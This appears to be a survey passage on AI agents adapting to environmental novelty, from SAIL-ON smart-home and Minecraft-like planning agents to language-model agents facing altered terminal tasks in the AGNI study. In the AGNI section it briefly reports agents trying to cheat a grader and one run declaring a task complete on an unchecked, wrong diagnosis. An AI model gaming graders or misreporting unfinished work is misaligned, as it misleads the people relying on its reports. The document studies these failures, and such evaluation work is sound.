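OTACON adapted best to novelties that gave it something useful to learn. When another person's data replaced the inhabitant's, NRP was 0.787 in the first 20 days but 1.177 over the whole novel period. With visitors, OTACON's accuracy was about one and a half times the baseline's, but it never fully compensated for the change. To do that, the classifier would have had to work out which person triggered each sensor, but it was not designed to represent more than one person.

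For the two harmless novelties, NRP was already above 1.03 in the first 20 days. OTACON's designers had tuned its classifier, and it was usually more accurate than the baseline before the novelty began, so the high NRP probably reflects this existing advantage more than adaptation.

Holder, Eaves and colleagues also compared OTACON with a classifier that retrained every day and received correct answers from the start. OTACON did about as well on most types of novelty, slightly worse on three, and better when another person's data appeared. Its main advantage was therefore that it needed no correct answers until it had detected a change, rather than higher accuracy.

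### Predicting difficulty from the domain

The researchers set the difficulty levels in the smart home by judgement, but DARPA's 2019 call had explicitly aimed for a theory of novelty, with quantitative measures that match how difficult novelties are for AI systems. Such measures would let an evaluator compare, for example, a hard novelty in Monopoly with an easy one in CartPole.

Doctor, Task and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains*, approached the problem through the domain, meaning the environment and the tasks in it. They distinguish complexity, which describes the space of possibilities in a domain, from difficulty, the challenge that a particular novelty poses within that space. They hypothesize that knowing a domain's complexity helps to predict how difficult a novelty will be.

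The measure has intrinsic components, which don't depend on the agent, and extrinsic ones, which do.

| Component | Kind | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Environment space | Intrinsic | Objects, other agents, relationships, rules and events |
| Task solution space | Intrinsic | The possible ways to complete the task |
| Performance space | Extrinsic | The range of scores an agent can get |
| Goal space | Extrinsic | The goals an agent might have |
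| Planning space | Extrinsic | The plans an agent could generate |
| Skills space | Extrinsic | The hardware and mental abilities an agent needs |

Doctor and colleagues propose three properties for measuring these spaces. Dimensionality is their size, such as the number of possible states and actions. Sparsity is how rare successful paths are. A task with ten choices between two options has 1,024 possible sequences. An agent choosing at random would succeed half the time if 512 of them worked, but on average only once in 1,024 attempts if just one did. Heterogeneity is the variety within a space, as when each state allows different actions or the same action has different effects in different places.

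The complexity of the environment and the complexity of the task can change in opposite directions. Adding a boulder to a maze makes the environment more complex because it contains a new kind of object, but it makes the task simpler if the boulder blocks a wrong turning. Similarly, 30 additional sensors in the smart home greatly increased the dimensionality of the data without reducing the baseline's performance.

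Their main example is an autonomous underwater vehicle that moved from a simulator to the sea. In the simulator, every change in the sensor readings corresponded to a meaningful change in the world, but at sea, noise produced many different readings for effectively the same situation. The vehicle treated each difference as a discrepancy and kept making new plans, which could leave it frozen or drifting off course. By the measure, the sea had a larger environment space and a more heterogeneous relationship between readings and states. The developers fixed this by grouping readings within certain bounds, so that small differences no longer triggered a new plan.

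This explains the failure well, but only in hindsight. Doctor and colleagues don't calculate a complexity value for the simulator or the sea, or show that such a value would have predicted the failure. They suggest combining the components into a single number but give no formula.

In a more quantitative example, the researchers trained neural networks on CartPole under one value of gravity, tested them under another, and recorded the fewest layers a network needed to keep the pole balanced for 100 or 200 seconds. Stronger gravity generally required more layers, while weaker gravity had less effect. The number of layers is a clear measure of how demanding a change is, at least for this kind of agent. But an evaluator can only find it by training many agents and testing them on the novelty, so it doesn't predict difficulty from the domain alone.

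Doctor and colleagues leave open whether tasks in a more complex domain are always harder or only harder on average. In 2025, Holder, who also worked on that paper, and his co-authors still knew of no clear set of variables for predicting a task's difficulty. They reported that DARPA's programme ended without meeting its goal of quantitative measures that match difficulty.

### Adapting without detecting

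Holder and colleagues report, as one lesson of the programme, that adaptation did not depend directly on accurate detection. They give no figures, but an independent evaluation of one of the Monopoly agents illustrates the point. *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (2021) reports that the agent played 100 games per trial against three baseline players and won 76% of normal games. The novelties involved new classes of object, changed attributes or changed representations. Each cell in the table gives the agent's detection accuracy, followed by its win rate.

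| Novelty | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| New classes | 40%; 71% | 47%; 65% | 48%; 29% |
| Changed attributes | 90%; 70% | 90%; 94% | 75%; 62% |
| Changed representations | 52%; 75% | 32%; 78% | 32%; 82% |

Detection accuracy and win rate were only weakly correlated across the nine cells (about 0.17). The agent detected hard changes in representation just 32% of the time, yet won more often than in normal games. It detected hard new classes 48% of the time but won only 29% of those games, while its best competitor detected them half as often and won 43%.

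Some agents don't rely on what changed, while others detect a novelty but don't know how to respond. The scoring for the programme's military simulation doesn't account for these differences. *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (2023) gives an agent the top score of 1 if it destroys the target within the time limit and without friendly casualties, and treats this score as a sign that the agent also detected and characterised the novelty. The Monopoly results suggest that a successful mission isn't enough to show that the agent did either.

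Detection can still be essential. In the smart home, OTACON received correct answers only after it raised an alarm, so it couldn't retrain without one. An alarm can also alert a human operator, which is useful even if the agent can't adapt. But looking for novelty takes time and computation that an agent could spend on its task, and Holder and colleagues conclude that designers have to balance detection against task performance.

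Characterisation was even less useful. In the final phase of the programme, the agents had to describe each novelty according to the hierarchy, in a language agreed with the evaluation teams. Holder and colleagues found that being able to do this did not significantly improve adaptation, possibly because the categories are too broad to guide a response. Labelling a novelty in a smart home as one that concerns relations doesn't identify which room's sensors have failed, and a classifier that simply retrains on new data needs neither piece of information. More specific diagnoses may matter more to planning agents that repair their own model of the world.

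### Secrecy and peer review

Hiding the novelties from agent designers also makes it harder for other researchers to check the results. Without access to a novelty or its generator, a peer reviewer can't tell whether a change was as demanding as its label suggests, or whether a software fault revealed it. Holder and colleagues acknowledge this problem but argue that hiding the novelties is essential for building agents that can handle an open world, because designers who can see the test can prepare for it, and the results then measure how well they prepared.

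The objection has less force if evaluators publish the novelties afterwards. Holder, Eaves and colleagues released both the smart-home generator and the data needed to reproduce the trials. Other researchers can now rerun those trials and check OTACON's results, but they can also build an agent with all 24 changes in mind. The evaluators of the Monopoly agents kept their generator private so that they could continue to test agents on unfamiliar changes.

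## Recovering from failed plans in Minecraft-like worlds

When a long plan fails, the agent has to find the step that no longer works and then either replace it or correct the knowledge behind it, whereas the smart-home agent could retrain its classifier without knowing what had changed. Several teams, many funded by DARPA's SAIL-ON programme, studied this problem using the same task, making a pogo stick in a world like that of the video game Minecraft. The player breaks trees for wood, turns the wood into planks and sticks, and uses them to make a tree tap at a crafting table. The player then uses the tap to extract rubber from a tree, and combines the rubber with more planks and sticks to make the pogo stick. In PolyCraft, a modified version of Minecraft, a solution takes about 60 actions.

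### The same scene as a picture and as a record

*NovelCraft* (Feeney, Schneider and colleagues, 2022) provides recordings of an agent performing this task. For each step, the dataset contains a 256-by-256-pixel image of the agent's view and a text record of the name and position of every object in the world, including those out of view. Some episodes include one of 51 kinds of added object, such as a jukebox or a block of explosives, that neither helps nor hinders the agent. In others, fences block trees, or the world contains an added species of tree that the agent can harvest more efficiently.

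An inserted object is trivial to find in the record because its unfamiliar name appears there from the first step, but the game's designers had to supply that name. Images can show the object without a supplied name, but only while it is in view, and it was in view in about a quarter of the frames of a typical altered episode.

Feeney and colleagues trained five standard detectors on normal pictures and tested them on kinds of object absent from training. NDCC measures the distance from a picture to the nearest normal class. ODIN and the deep ensemble use the confidence of image classifiers, the one-class SVM draws a boundary around the normal pictures, and the autoencoder uses reconstruction error. Both rates in the table are fractions of frames.

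| Detector | AUROC | False positive rate when it catches 95% of novel frames | Novel frames caught when 80% of alarms are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| NDCC | 0.745 | 91% | 2.6% |
| ODIN | 0.705 | 100% | 0.1% |
| Autoencoder | 0.689 | 78% | 2.7% |
| One-class SVM | 0.584 | 90% | 0% |
| Deep ensemble | 0.554 | 100% | 2.9% |

No detector was usable at either setting. Those that caught nearly all the novel frames also raised alarms on most normal ones, and those with few false alarms missed at least 97% of the novel frames. More training data did not reliably help. NDCC's AUROC fell from 0.806 to 0.745 when Feeney and colleagues added 125,000 pictures from the standard environment to its original training set of about 7,000.

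Earlier tests of such detectors mostly used photographs of one large, centred object, whereas an object in PolyCraft often appears at the edge of the view or behind something else. Feeney and colleagues don't break down the scores by object or size, so the reasons for the misses are partly conjecture. The autoencoder may miss small objects because it reconstructs patches of 32 by 32 pixels and averages their errors over the picture, which has room for about 60 patches. If an object fills one patch and makes its error five times the normal value, the average rises by only 7%, possibly less than the difference between two ordinary views. The classifiers learned to separate five normal classes, which doesn't require them to represent a small jukebox in the background.

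Feeney and colleagues removed from the test every frame in which the object covered less than 1% of the picture, roughly a square of 26 by 26 pixels, because they could not label such frames reliably. The detectors would probably have missed even more on complete episodes.

Irrelevant objects are also hard to notice because they leave no trace in what the agent does. Changes that affect play do leave one. For a second test, Feeney and colleagues hid the unfamiliar names in the records and trained a network to predict the agent's inventory, the object in its hand and the object in front of it from the previous five steps. The changes were the fences, the new trees, a character who supplies the player and a thief. Over whole episodes, the network had an AUROC of 0.815, the picture-based autoencoder 0.816 and the two combined 0.852. With the threshold set so that 95% of alarms were correct,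 the combination caught 75% of the altered episodes, compared with 66% for pictures and 5% for records. It also raised false alarms in 22% of normal episodes. (Such a rate is compatible with 95% correct alarms because, as the published rates imply, about 85% of the test episodes were altered.)

### A failed action as the alarm

A planning agent can use a simpler signal. In *RAPid-Learn*, Goel, Shukla and colleagues (2022) described the normal pogo-stick world to their agent using symbolic operators. An operator is a named action with preconditions, which must hold before the action, and effects, which should hold afterwards. To extract rubber, for example, the agent must hold a tree tap and face a tree, and the effect is one more unit of rubber. A planner chains operators into a sequence that leads to a pogo stick.

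After each action, the agent checks whether the expected effects occurred. If they didn't, the plan is at an impasse, and the agent treats the failure as novelty. This method needs no threshold or sample of normal scores, and it identifies the step that went wrong. It suits the test world, where the agent sees everything relevant and actions never fail by chance. Goel and colleagues argue that the method doesn't depend on these conditions. But if a normal action failed one time in 20, a single failure could be an isolated anomaly, and the agent would again need a rule for how much evidence is enough.

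Recovery then has five steps:

1. The agent checks whether it has already learned a routine for the failed operator. If so, it runs that routine.
2. If not, it starts reinforcement learning. Each training episode begins with the old plan, which the agent follows as far as the failed step.
3. From there it explores, with both basic movements and its existing operators. It earns 1,000 points for reaching a state from which the planner can complete the task. This can be the state the failed operator should have produced or one further along the plan.
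4. It loses 350 points if it reaches such a state but has made the goal impossible, for instance by using up its wood. Every other step costs 1 point.
5. Once the new routine succeeds consistently, the agent stores it and returns to the plan.

Goel and colleagues assume that whatever is new caused the impasse, so they guide the exploration towards it. The agent sometimes begins by walking to an unfamiliar object, and it favours new actions and the failed operator. One version adjusts its preference for each action by

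c√(ln t / N),

where t is the number of steps so far, N is the number of times the agent has tried the action and c is a constant. The agent adds this amount for favoured actions and subtracts it for the others. Like the visit-count bonuses in Montezuma's Revenge, the adjustment shrinks with repetition, but it counts actions instead of states.

### The rubber tree from start to finish

In the hardest novelty, ordinary trees stop yielding rubber and a rubber tree appears. The agent gains two actions, one for placing the tap and one for walking to the rubber tree. To get rubber, it must place the tap next to the rubber tree and extract from there.

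The agent's operators include none of this, so the planner produces the old plan. The agent breaks trees, makes planks, sticks and a tap, then faces an ordinary tree and tries to extract rubber. Its rubber count stays at zero, which is the impasse. During training, some attempts fail because the agent turns too many planks into sticks and can no longer make a pogo stick. It eventually learns to stand one block from the rubber tree, place the tap and extract rubber. Once the rubber count rises, the planner finds a plan from that state to the goal.

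The next step of the plan, breaking the tree in front of the agent, also fails because the rubber tree is unbreakable. The agent has to learn how to get past this second impasse before it can craft the pogo stick. Adaptation took about 28,500 steps on average, after which the agent succeeded in 95% of test episodes.

The agent's vocabulary has no term for standing one block from a tree or in front of a placed tap, so a planner could not have found the solution by rearranging its existing operators. This is the main argument for adding reinforcement learning.

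### Quick recovery with a head start

Goel and colleagues compared RAPid-Learn with two reinforcement learning agents that had mastered the normal task before the change and continued training after it. Policy reuse starts from the old policy, and actor-critic transfer also keeps the old estimates of each state's value. Each cell shows the number of steps needed to adapt, then the success rate after adapting.

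| Novelty | RAPid-Learn, count-based guidance | RAPid-Learn, no guidance | Actor-critic transfer | Policy reuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubber tree | 28,500; 95% | 37,300; 91% | Did not converge | Did not converge |
| Trees need an axe and the crafting table is on fire (easy versions) | 4,020; 97% | 6,930; 98% | 176,000; 93% | 808,000; 92% |
| Trees need an axe, which the agent must first find | 2,350; 95% | 1,490; 84% | 98,000; 90% | 557,000; 92% |
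| The table is on fire and the agent must first find water | 8,610; 98% | 5,120; 98% | 167,000; 90% | 790,000; 94% |
| Trees yield planks by scraping, not logs by breaking | 6,820; 86% | 1,720; 96% | 68,600; 93% | 193,000; 94% |

Where the other agents converged, the guided version needed 10 to 240 times fewer steps. However, it succeeded less often than both comparison agents on scraping, and the unguided version succeeded less often than both on the axe. Goel and colleagues describe RAPid-Learn as consistently better, but this is true only if one picks its best version for each novelty, which an agent facing an unknown change could not do.

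RAPid-Learn was also faster partly because it had a complete description of the normal task and had to learn only the broken step, while the other agents had to fit the whole task into one policy. Goel and colleagues acknowledge this and gave the other agents extra rewards for intermediate steps during their original training. The figures are now mainly of historical interest, since RAPid-Learn's learner was a network with a single hidden layer of 24 units and none of the agents used a language model.

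### Correcting the model instead of working around it

Even after the agent learns to use the rubber tree, RAPid-Learn leaves the false operator in place and runs the new routine only when that operator fails. Hydra, another planning agent, instead changes the model it plans with. According to Holder and colleagues, its developers evaluated it on PolyCraft, a three-dimensional cart and pole, and Angry Birds. In *Novelty Accommodating Multi-Agent Planning in High Fidelity Simulated Open World* (2024), Chao, Piotrowski and colleagues then adapted it to simulated air missions, in which aircraft have to destroy a target and avoid surface-to-air missiles.

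Hydra's planning model predicts a sequence of states, and the agent compares these with what it observes. The inconsistency score is

C = Σ γⁱ ‖observed stateᵢ − expected stateᵢ‖,

where the sum runs over all agents and steps i. The discount γ lies between 0 and 1 and gives later steps less weight, because small prediction errors accumulate. Suppose γ is 0.9 and an aircraft is exactly where the model predicts on steps 1 and 2 but two units away on step 3. The score is 0.9³ × 2, or about 1.46. If this exceeds a threshold set to allow for ordinary noise, Hydra starts a repair.

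A repair is a set of small changes to the model, each raising or lowering one variable by a fixed amount. Hydra tries these changes in turn, recalculates what the model would have predicted, and keeps those that bring the prediction closer to the observations. It continues until the score is below the threshold. If several repairs fit equally well, it chooses the one that changes the model least. For example, when a missile destroyed an aircraft that should have been out of range, Hydra increased the missile's range in the model by one grid cell. The revised model would have predicted the loss, and the planner used it to find a route around the larger danger zone.

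Hydra does this search inside its own model. In the simpler of two military simulators, each repair took between 7 and 74 seconds, and five of the six types of novelty needed only one repair. RAPid-Learn needed thousands of steps in the changed world itself, which would be costly if each step involved a real aircraft.

In these missions, several aircraft act at once in continuous time, so the observed steps don't line up with the predicted ones. Chao and colleagues therefore simplified the score to compare only the final states, and added a penalty of 10 for a lost aircraft.

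### Right responses from wrong explanations

In the simpler simulator, Hydra detected all six types of novelty, usually after one battle. The more realistic simulator was much harder. The table compares Hydra's results in the realistic simulator with those of an agent that never repairs its model. The first two columns of figures cover battles after the change, first for the agent without repair and then for Hydra.

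| Novelty | Targets destroyed | Aircraft surviving | Hydra's false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer missile range | 0%; 9% | 0%; 64% | 22% |
| Tougher target | 0%; 64% | 100%; 93% | 17% |
| Severe weather | 0%; 71% | 100%; 100% | 0% |

With the longer missile range, Hydra learned to save most of its aircraft but rarely completed the mission. It also did worse than the other agent before anything had changed, destroying 78% and 83% of targets in the first two cases, while the other agent destroyed them all. In both cases, Hydra's success rate and false positive rate add up to 100%, so the false alarms and failed missions were probably the same battles. Chao and colleagues say their planning model does not yet account for all the normal randomness of this simulator.

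Repair can also fail because of randomness. After Hydra corrected the missile range in the simpler simulator, aircraft still sometimes entered that range, and they escaped about half the time. The model predicted that every aircraft would survive, so the score was 10 whenever one was lost, and no available repair could reduce it.

The score can also fall to zero when Hydra has misidentified the change. When enemy aircraft changed their patrol area, or a new and more advanced type appeared, Hydra often made the same repair as before, increasing the missile range in its model. The new route around this imaginary danger zone happened to avoid the enemy aircraft too. Chao and colleagues count this as successful accommodation based on a misclassification. It fits the programme's finding that characterisation did little for adaptation, but the success depends on the enemy's position. If the aircraft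 later patrolled the new route, Hydra's model would not predict the danger.

### What the designers' symbols leave out

Hydra can repair only the variables that Chao and colleagues chose by hand: areas of bad weather, no-fly zones, protected sites near a target, missile ranges and the damage an enemy can withstand. If a model allowed 100 single changes, there would be a million possible sequences of three, so searching for a repair that could alter anything would take too long. Because a repair only adjusts existing variables, this version of Hydra could perhaps learn that ordinary trees yield no rubber, but it could not add placing a tap to its plans. Chao and colleagues name more expressive changes as future work. Coltrane, another agent that Holder and colleagues describe, searches for minimal changes to its model by writing small probabilistic programs.

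RAPid-Learn can learn behaviour for which it has no symbols, but it too gets help from its designers. Its sensor has a separate channel for every kind of object that could appear, including the new ones, and the environment gives it the new actions by name. Guided exploration depends on the separate channels because the agent must know which object is unfamiliar before it can walk to it. If the agent used a camera instead, it would first have to detect new objects in images, which the NovelCraft detectors did badly.

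Because RAPid-Learn relies on broken plans to detect novelty, it can also miss changes that leave its plans working. Suppose trees take ten times as many blows to fell, and the agent's operator for breaking a tree repeats the blow until the tree falls. Every expected effect still occurs, so RAPid-Learn would continue with the slow plan even if there were a faster source of wood nearby. In Boult and colleagues' terms, this is an ignored novelty with regret. The agent would also miss a beneficial change, such as a tree that yields extra wood. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that their method handles only novelties that cause an impasse, and say that they are working on beneficial, detrimental and irrelevant ones. In 2024, Goel and other colleagues published a broader design that adds computer vision and counterfactual reasoning, but it still responds to violations of the planner's expectations.

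Hydra is less limited in principle because its score can include any quantity the model predicts, but in the military version the score covers only the final status and position of aircraft, the status of other entities, and reports of damage to protected sites. The score would be zero if a headwind doubled fuel consumption but every aircraft still completed its mission and returned home.

### Agents that extend their own vocabulary

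Newer agents learn some of what designers supplied in Goel and colleagues' work. WorldCloner, the agent in *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change*, keeps a symbolic world model that it can update quickly after a change. It then trains its policy partly on simulated experience from that model, so it needs fewer steps in the real environment. Even an imperfect model helped, because without it the change made the agent forget so much. According to the same study, the rules in such a model are hard to learn for complex continuous motion, such as that of some robots, without prior knowledge.

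*Curiosity-Driven Imagination* (Lorang, Lu and Scheutz, 2025) goes further with an agent that learns new operators after a failure. The agent gets a bonus for exploring states that are hard to predict, and it records the symbolic state before and after each change. The changes become the new operator's effects, and the facts that held every time beforehand become its preconditions. If a closed door stops the agent from reaching a table, it may first learn only that going to the table fails. Once it has reached the table through the open door, it can add the open door as a precondition. It also forms hypothetical plans from the operators it has learned and rewards itself for progress along them. Lorang and colleagues report that the agent adapted faster than earlier combinations of planning and learning in a simulated robot task with a series of novelties. But it starts with a fixed list of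 objects and predicates, so it could not learn the open-door precondition if "open" were not on the list.

*SCOPE* (2026) addresses that gap by building symbols from images and a description of the task. The symbols describe an object's current state, its lasting properties and its relations to other objects. The agent can then plan with these symbols or explore, adding more as it finds and handles new objects. It doesn't need a complete list of symbols at the start, but its planning depends on perception. If the agent overlooks a small object in an image, that object gets no symbol, and the planner can't use or avoid it.

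## Language-model agents when the software environment changes

The planning agents in the Minecraft-like worlds could check each action against a list of expected effects. A language-model agent working in a computer terminal has no such list. It reads the task and types commands, using the output to decide what to type next and relying on what it learned in training about how computers usually behave. It may assume, without saying so, that a folder is writable or that a command has its usual options. *When Successful Strategies Fail* describes a way to find such assumptions, break them one at a time and measure how well agents recover.

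### Breaking an assumption behind a working solution

AGNI (Assumption-Guided Novelty Injection) is a generator that changes the environment of a terminal task but not its instruction or its grader, the script that checks the result. It starts from successful runs, because a change chosen without them might not affect how agents solve the task, or might make the task impossible.

The paper illustrates the idea with a strategy that saves a file in a folder called /workspace. If the instruction asked for a report in that folder, AGNI would proceed as follows:

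1. A language model, the solver, attempts the original task eight times, and AGNI keeps the task if at least one attempt succeeds. The successful runs save the report straight to /workspace.
2. An analyser model reads the runs and lists what they relied on that the instruction didn't guarantee. One item on the list is that /workspace is writable.
3. A generator model proposes changes that would break these assumptions. They can affect what the agent observes, how it can act, what it is permitted to do, or how the environment responds. Making /workspace read-only affects what it is permitted to do.
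4. Another model call builds the altered environment and writes an adapted solution, which restores write access before saving the report. The instruction doesn't mention the change.
5. AGNI runs both solutions. It keeps the change only if the old solution fails, here because it can't save the file, and the adapted one passes.
6. The solver attempts the altered task eight times and has to succeed at least once. The analyser then reads these runs, and AGNI rejects the change if a run succeeded without adapting or tried to cheat the grader.

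These checks show only that one known solution has stopped working and another exists. Unlike the solution distance in Angry Birds, they don't estimate how many solutions remain. Any method that completes the original task counts as adaptation, so a tested agent doesn't have to find the solution AGNI wrote.

The researchers applied AGNI to three collections of terminal tasks. They selected 140 pairs of original and altered tasks from Endless Terminals, 118 from TB-Lite and 87 from Terminal-Bench 2.

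### Three ways to measure the damage

Let P_base be the share of attempts that succeed on the original tasks, P_novel the share on the altered tasks, and P_disc the share on the altered tasks when the instruction discloses the change. The adaptation gap is the number of percentage points the agent loses:

adaptation gap = P_base − P_novel.

The relative loss is the fraction of its original success that it loses:

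relative loss = (P_base − P_novel)/P_base.

The disclosure gain is the improvement from knowing about the change:

disclosure gain = P_disc − P_novel.

Suppose an agent completes 80% of the original tasks, 50% of the altered ones, and 70% of the altered ones when told what has changed. Its adaptation gap is 30 points, its relative loss is 37.5%, and its disclosure gain is 20 points. Telling the agent what changed recovers two thirds of the gap, which suggests that most of its difficulty lay in identifying the change. The other 10 points reflect how much harder the altered tasks are even with that knowledge.

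### Seven models, two rankings

The researchers tested seven models, with five attempts per task and at most 32 turns per attempt. Each table cell gives the success rate on the original tasks, then on the altered ones. The brackets contain the adaptation gap in points and the relative loss, which is calculated from the published rates.

| Model | Endless Terminals | TB-Lite | Terminal-Bench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
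| GPT-5.5 | 97.0%, 74.5% (22.5; 23%) | 93.2%, 71.7% (21.5; 23%) | 88.8%, 79.7% (9.1; 10%) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5%, 61.9% (32.6; 34%) | 65.0%, 39.5% (25.5; 39%) | 75.9%, 46.6% (29.3; 39%) |
| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7%, 74.7% (18.0; 19%) | 83.6%, 58.3% (25.3; 30%) | 73.8%, 61.4% (12.4; 17%) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4%, 74.2% (15.1; 17%) | 70.2%, 49.3% (20.8; 30%) | 66.0%, 54.0% (12.0; 18%) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6%, 29.4% (49.2; 63%) | 52.7%, 17.6% (35.1; 67%) | 28.0%, 13.3% (14.7; 53%) |
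| Grok-4.20 | 71.9%, 35.5% (36.4; 51%) | 48.3%, 16.6% (31.7; 66%) | 40.0%, 16.6% (23.4; 59%) |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5%, 23.6% (40.9; 63%) | 32.4%, 10.3% (22.1; 68%) | 21.1%, 6.9% (14.3; 68%) |

Every model did worse on the altered tasks in all three collections. Success on the original tasks did not reliably predict how well a model adapted. On Endless Terminals, GPT-5.4-mini beat Kimi-2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash before the changes but scored over 12 points lower than either afterwards.

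The gap and the relative loss rank the models differently. On Terminal-Bench 2, GPT-5.4-mini has the largest gap, 29.3 points, while Mistral-Large-3's is only 14.3. But Mistral-Large-3 completed just 21.1% of the original tasks, so it could not have lost more than 21.1 points. It lost about 68% of its original success, while GPT-5.4-mini lost 39%, which puts GPT-5.4-mini fourth of the seven models by relative loss. The gap is more useful for counting additional failures across a fixed set of tasks, while the relative loss is more relevant to a user whose agent already does a job reliably and whose software is about to change.

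Neither measure estimates the damage from a typical software change, because the researchers chose the mix of mild and severe novelties. They sorted candidates partly by how much each one lowered the performance of GPT-5.4-mini and a weaker model, Ministral-14B, and then sampled across the resulting groups. GPT-5.4-mini was also one of the models tested. The models ran with different settings. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4-mini used high reasoning effort, so they generated more intermediate reasoning before acting, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Grok-4.20 ran without a reasoning mode.

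### Telling the agent what has changed

For the disclosure test, a model added a note of two to six sentences to each instruction. A note could say that /workspace is read-only but could not suggest how to restore access. On Endless Terminals, the notes closed an average of 71.7% of the adaptation gap, with a range of 59.2% to 82.1% across the tested models.

The agents may have seen the change even without a note. A note gives the agent a correct diagnosis as well as the evidence, before the agent commits to a plan. It might also help just by making the agent more careful, since the instruction now warns of something unusual.

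One way to test the last possibility is to warn an agent to check for a change without telling it the new facts. *EnvOS* (Kadu, Gopal and colleagues, 2026) did this with agents that operate ordinary office software. In a clinic-booking task, the location of an appointment changed after the agent had seen it. Claude Opus 5 booked correctly in none of 16 tasks when the confirmation page added no information. It succeeded in 2 of 16 when the page displayed a reminder to check and a link to the original record, and in 15 of 16 when the page also displayed the current location.

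Greater caution therefore explains little of the improvement in this case. However, showing the new location gives the agent the value it needs, so it helps more than a note that only describes a change. The result also may not extend far beyond this task. When Kadu and colleagues changed a reimbursement limit during an insurance-claim task, Claude Opus 5 rechecked the policy without a reminder and succeeded in all ten attempts. Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded in one of ten attempts, and in nine of ten when the page displayed the current policy, but the increase was not statistically significant after correction for the study's other tests.

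### From noticing a change to fixing it

To find where runs failed, AGNI used GPT-5.5 to label every turn of the altered Endless Terminals tasks. The labels marked when evidence of the change appeared and when the agent recognised it as unexpected, diagnosed the cause and successfully revised its strategy. GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 recognised the change about equally often, in 80.6% and 80.0% of runs. GPT-5.5 diagnosed the cause in 78.5% of runs and successfully revised its strategy in 77.5%, compared with 55.3% and 47.1% for Grok-4.20.

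In one altered task, the agent had to repair pip, the program that installs Python packages, but the environment contained a new setting that stopped pip from searching for packages. In two runs, GPT-OSS-120B restored pip but found that it still couldn't install anything. In one, the agent inspected the configuration, removed the setting and tested an installation. In the other, it blamed the version of Python without checking and declared the task complete.

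Some changes don't cause an error message, so an agent that waits for a command to fail would miss them. In a task about counting warnings in log files, AGNI changed how the files encoded text, so an ordinary search ran normally and found nothing. In one run, GPT-5.4-mini examined the raw bytes and corrected the count. GPT-5.5, usually the stronger model, repeated the search in one of its runs and reported that there were no warnings.

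The next table compares how the models behaved on the altered Endless Terminals tasks. A retry repeats a failed approach or makes only a superficial change to it. The last two columns give the success rates for runs where the agent revised its strategy with a diagnosis and for runs where it revised its strategy without one.

| Model | Runs with a retry | Runs ended right after a failed or partial step | Success, revised after diagnosis | Success, revised without diagnosis |
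|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 9.8% | 14% | 96% | 68% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 15.2% | 20% | 86% | 59% |
| Kimi-2.6 | 18.1% | 11% | 87% | 50% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 17.4% | 12% | 86% | 70% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 27.8% | 21% | 64% | 22% |
| Grok-4.20 | 40.7% | 16% | 64% | 20% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 28.1% | 31% | 57% | 16% |

Every model succeeded more often when it diagnosed the change before making a revision. This doesn't prove that the diagnosis caused the success, because an obvious change may be easier both to diagnose and to fix. The disclosure test is better evidence that diagnosis matters, because giving agents the diagnosis on the same tasks closed most of the gap.

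A terminal agent is considered to have diagnosed the problem only if it identifies the cause precisely enough to guide a fix. This standard requires more detail than the broad categories in DARPA's programme, where describing a novelty correctly did little to help agents adapt.

Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, similarly found that agents often see useful information without acting on it. On an earlier version of Terminal-Bench, they placed a file containing the complete solution in the agent's working folder. Agents saw the file in 79% to 81% of runs but opened or used it in only 37% to 50%. In AppWorld, a set of everyday digital tasks, agents saw documentation for a command that returns the solution in over 90% of runs but used the command in fewer than 7%. Engländer and colleagues attribute this to a lack of curiosity about unexpected information.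 The comparison with AGNI is loose because the agents' usual strategies still worked, so they had less reason to investigate. An agent might also avoid a file labelled as the solution because using it looks like cheating.

### More reasoning

More reasoning before each action could help an agent diagnose a change. Raising reasoning effort from low to high increased GPT-5.4-mini's success on the altered Endless Terminals tasks from 41.5% to 61.9% and GPT-OSS-120B's from 22.2% to 35.3%. Both models improved less on the original tasks, so the gap between original and altered tasks narrowed from 44.0 to 32.6 points for GPT-5.4-mini and from 52.8 to 48.9 points for GPT-OSS-120B. Engländer and colleagues likewise found that GPT-OSS-120B used the planted solution in 11% of Terminal-Bench runs at low effort and 37% at high effort.

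Kimi-2.6 did not follow this pattern. Its success on the altered tasks rose from 65.5% with no reasoning to 74.7% at medium effort, then fell to 70.8% at high effort. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the smallest gap on Endless Terminals without using a reasoning mode, so models can evidently adapt well without extra reasoning.

### Training on altered environments

If an agent's assumptions come from training, training in more varied environments might weaken them. The researchers tested this with Qwen3-8B, a model with about 8 billion parameters, and 8,000 training tasks from Endless Terminals, split into two sets of 4,000. In standard training, the model practised on both sets. In unpaired novelty training, it practised on one set unchanged and on AGNI's altered versions of the other. In paired novelty training, it practised on the original and altered versions of a single set. All three used the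 same number of tasks, and none of the tasks appeared in the test.

Most of the experiments used GRPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm from the mathematics experiments. One used ECHO, which also trains the model to predict the terminal's output. The table gives results on the Endless Terminals test.

| Training of Qwen3-8B | Original tasks | Altered tasks | Adaptation gap (points) | Relative loss |
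|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.3% | 7.1% | 29.2 | 80% |
| Standard, GRPO | 56.9% | 11.1% | 45.8 | 80% |
| Standard, ECHO | 68.7% | 26.3% | 42.4 | 62% |
| Unpaired novelty, GRPO | 56.2% | 27.6% | 28.6 | 51% |
| Paired novelty, GRPO | 59.8% | 29.5% | 30.4 | 51% |
| Paired novelty, GRPO, with labelled actions | 64.3% | 37.9% | 26.4 | 41% |

Novelty training more than doubled success on the altered tasks compared with standard GRPO, without reducing success on the original ones. Standard training with either GRPO or ECHO made the model worse at adapting as measured by the adaptation gap, but when measured by relative loss, GRPO made no difference and ECHO helped considerably. The ECHO model never practised on altered tasks, yet it did almost as well on them as the model with unpaired novelty training. Learning to predict the terminal's output may have helped it recognise unexpected results,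 although the researchers did not test this explanation.

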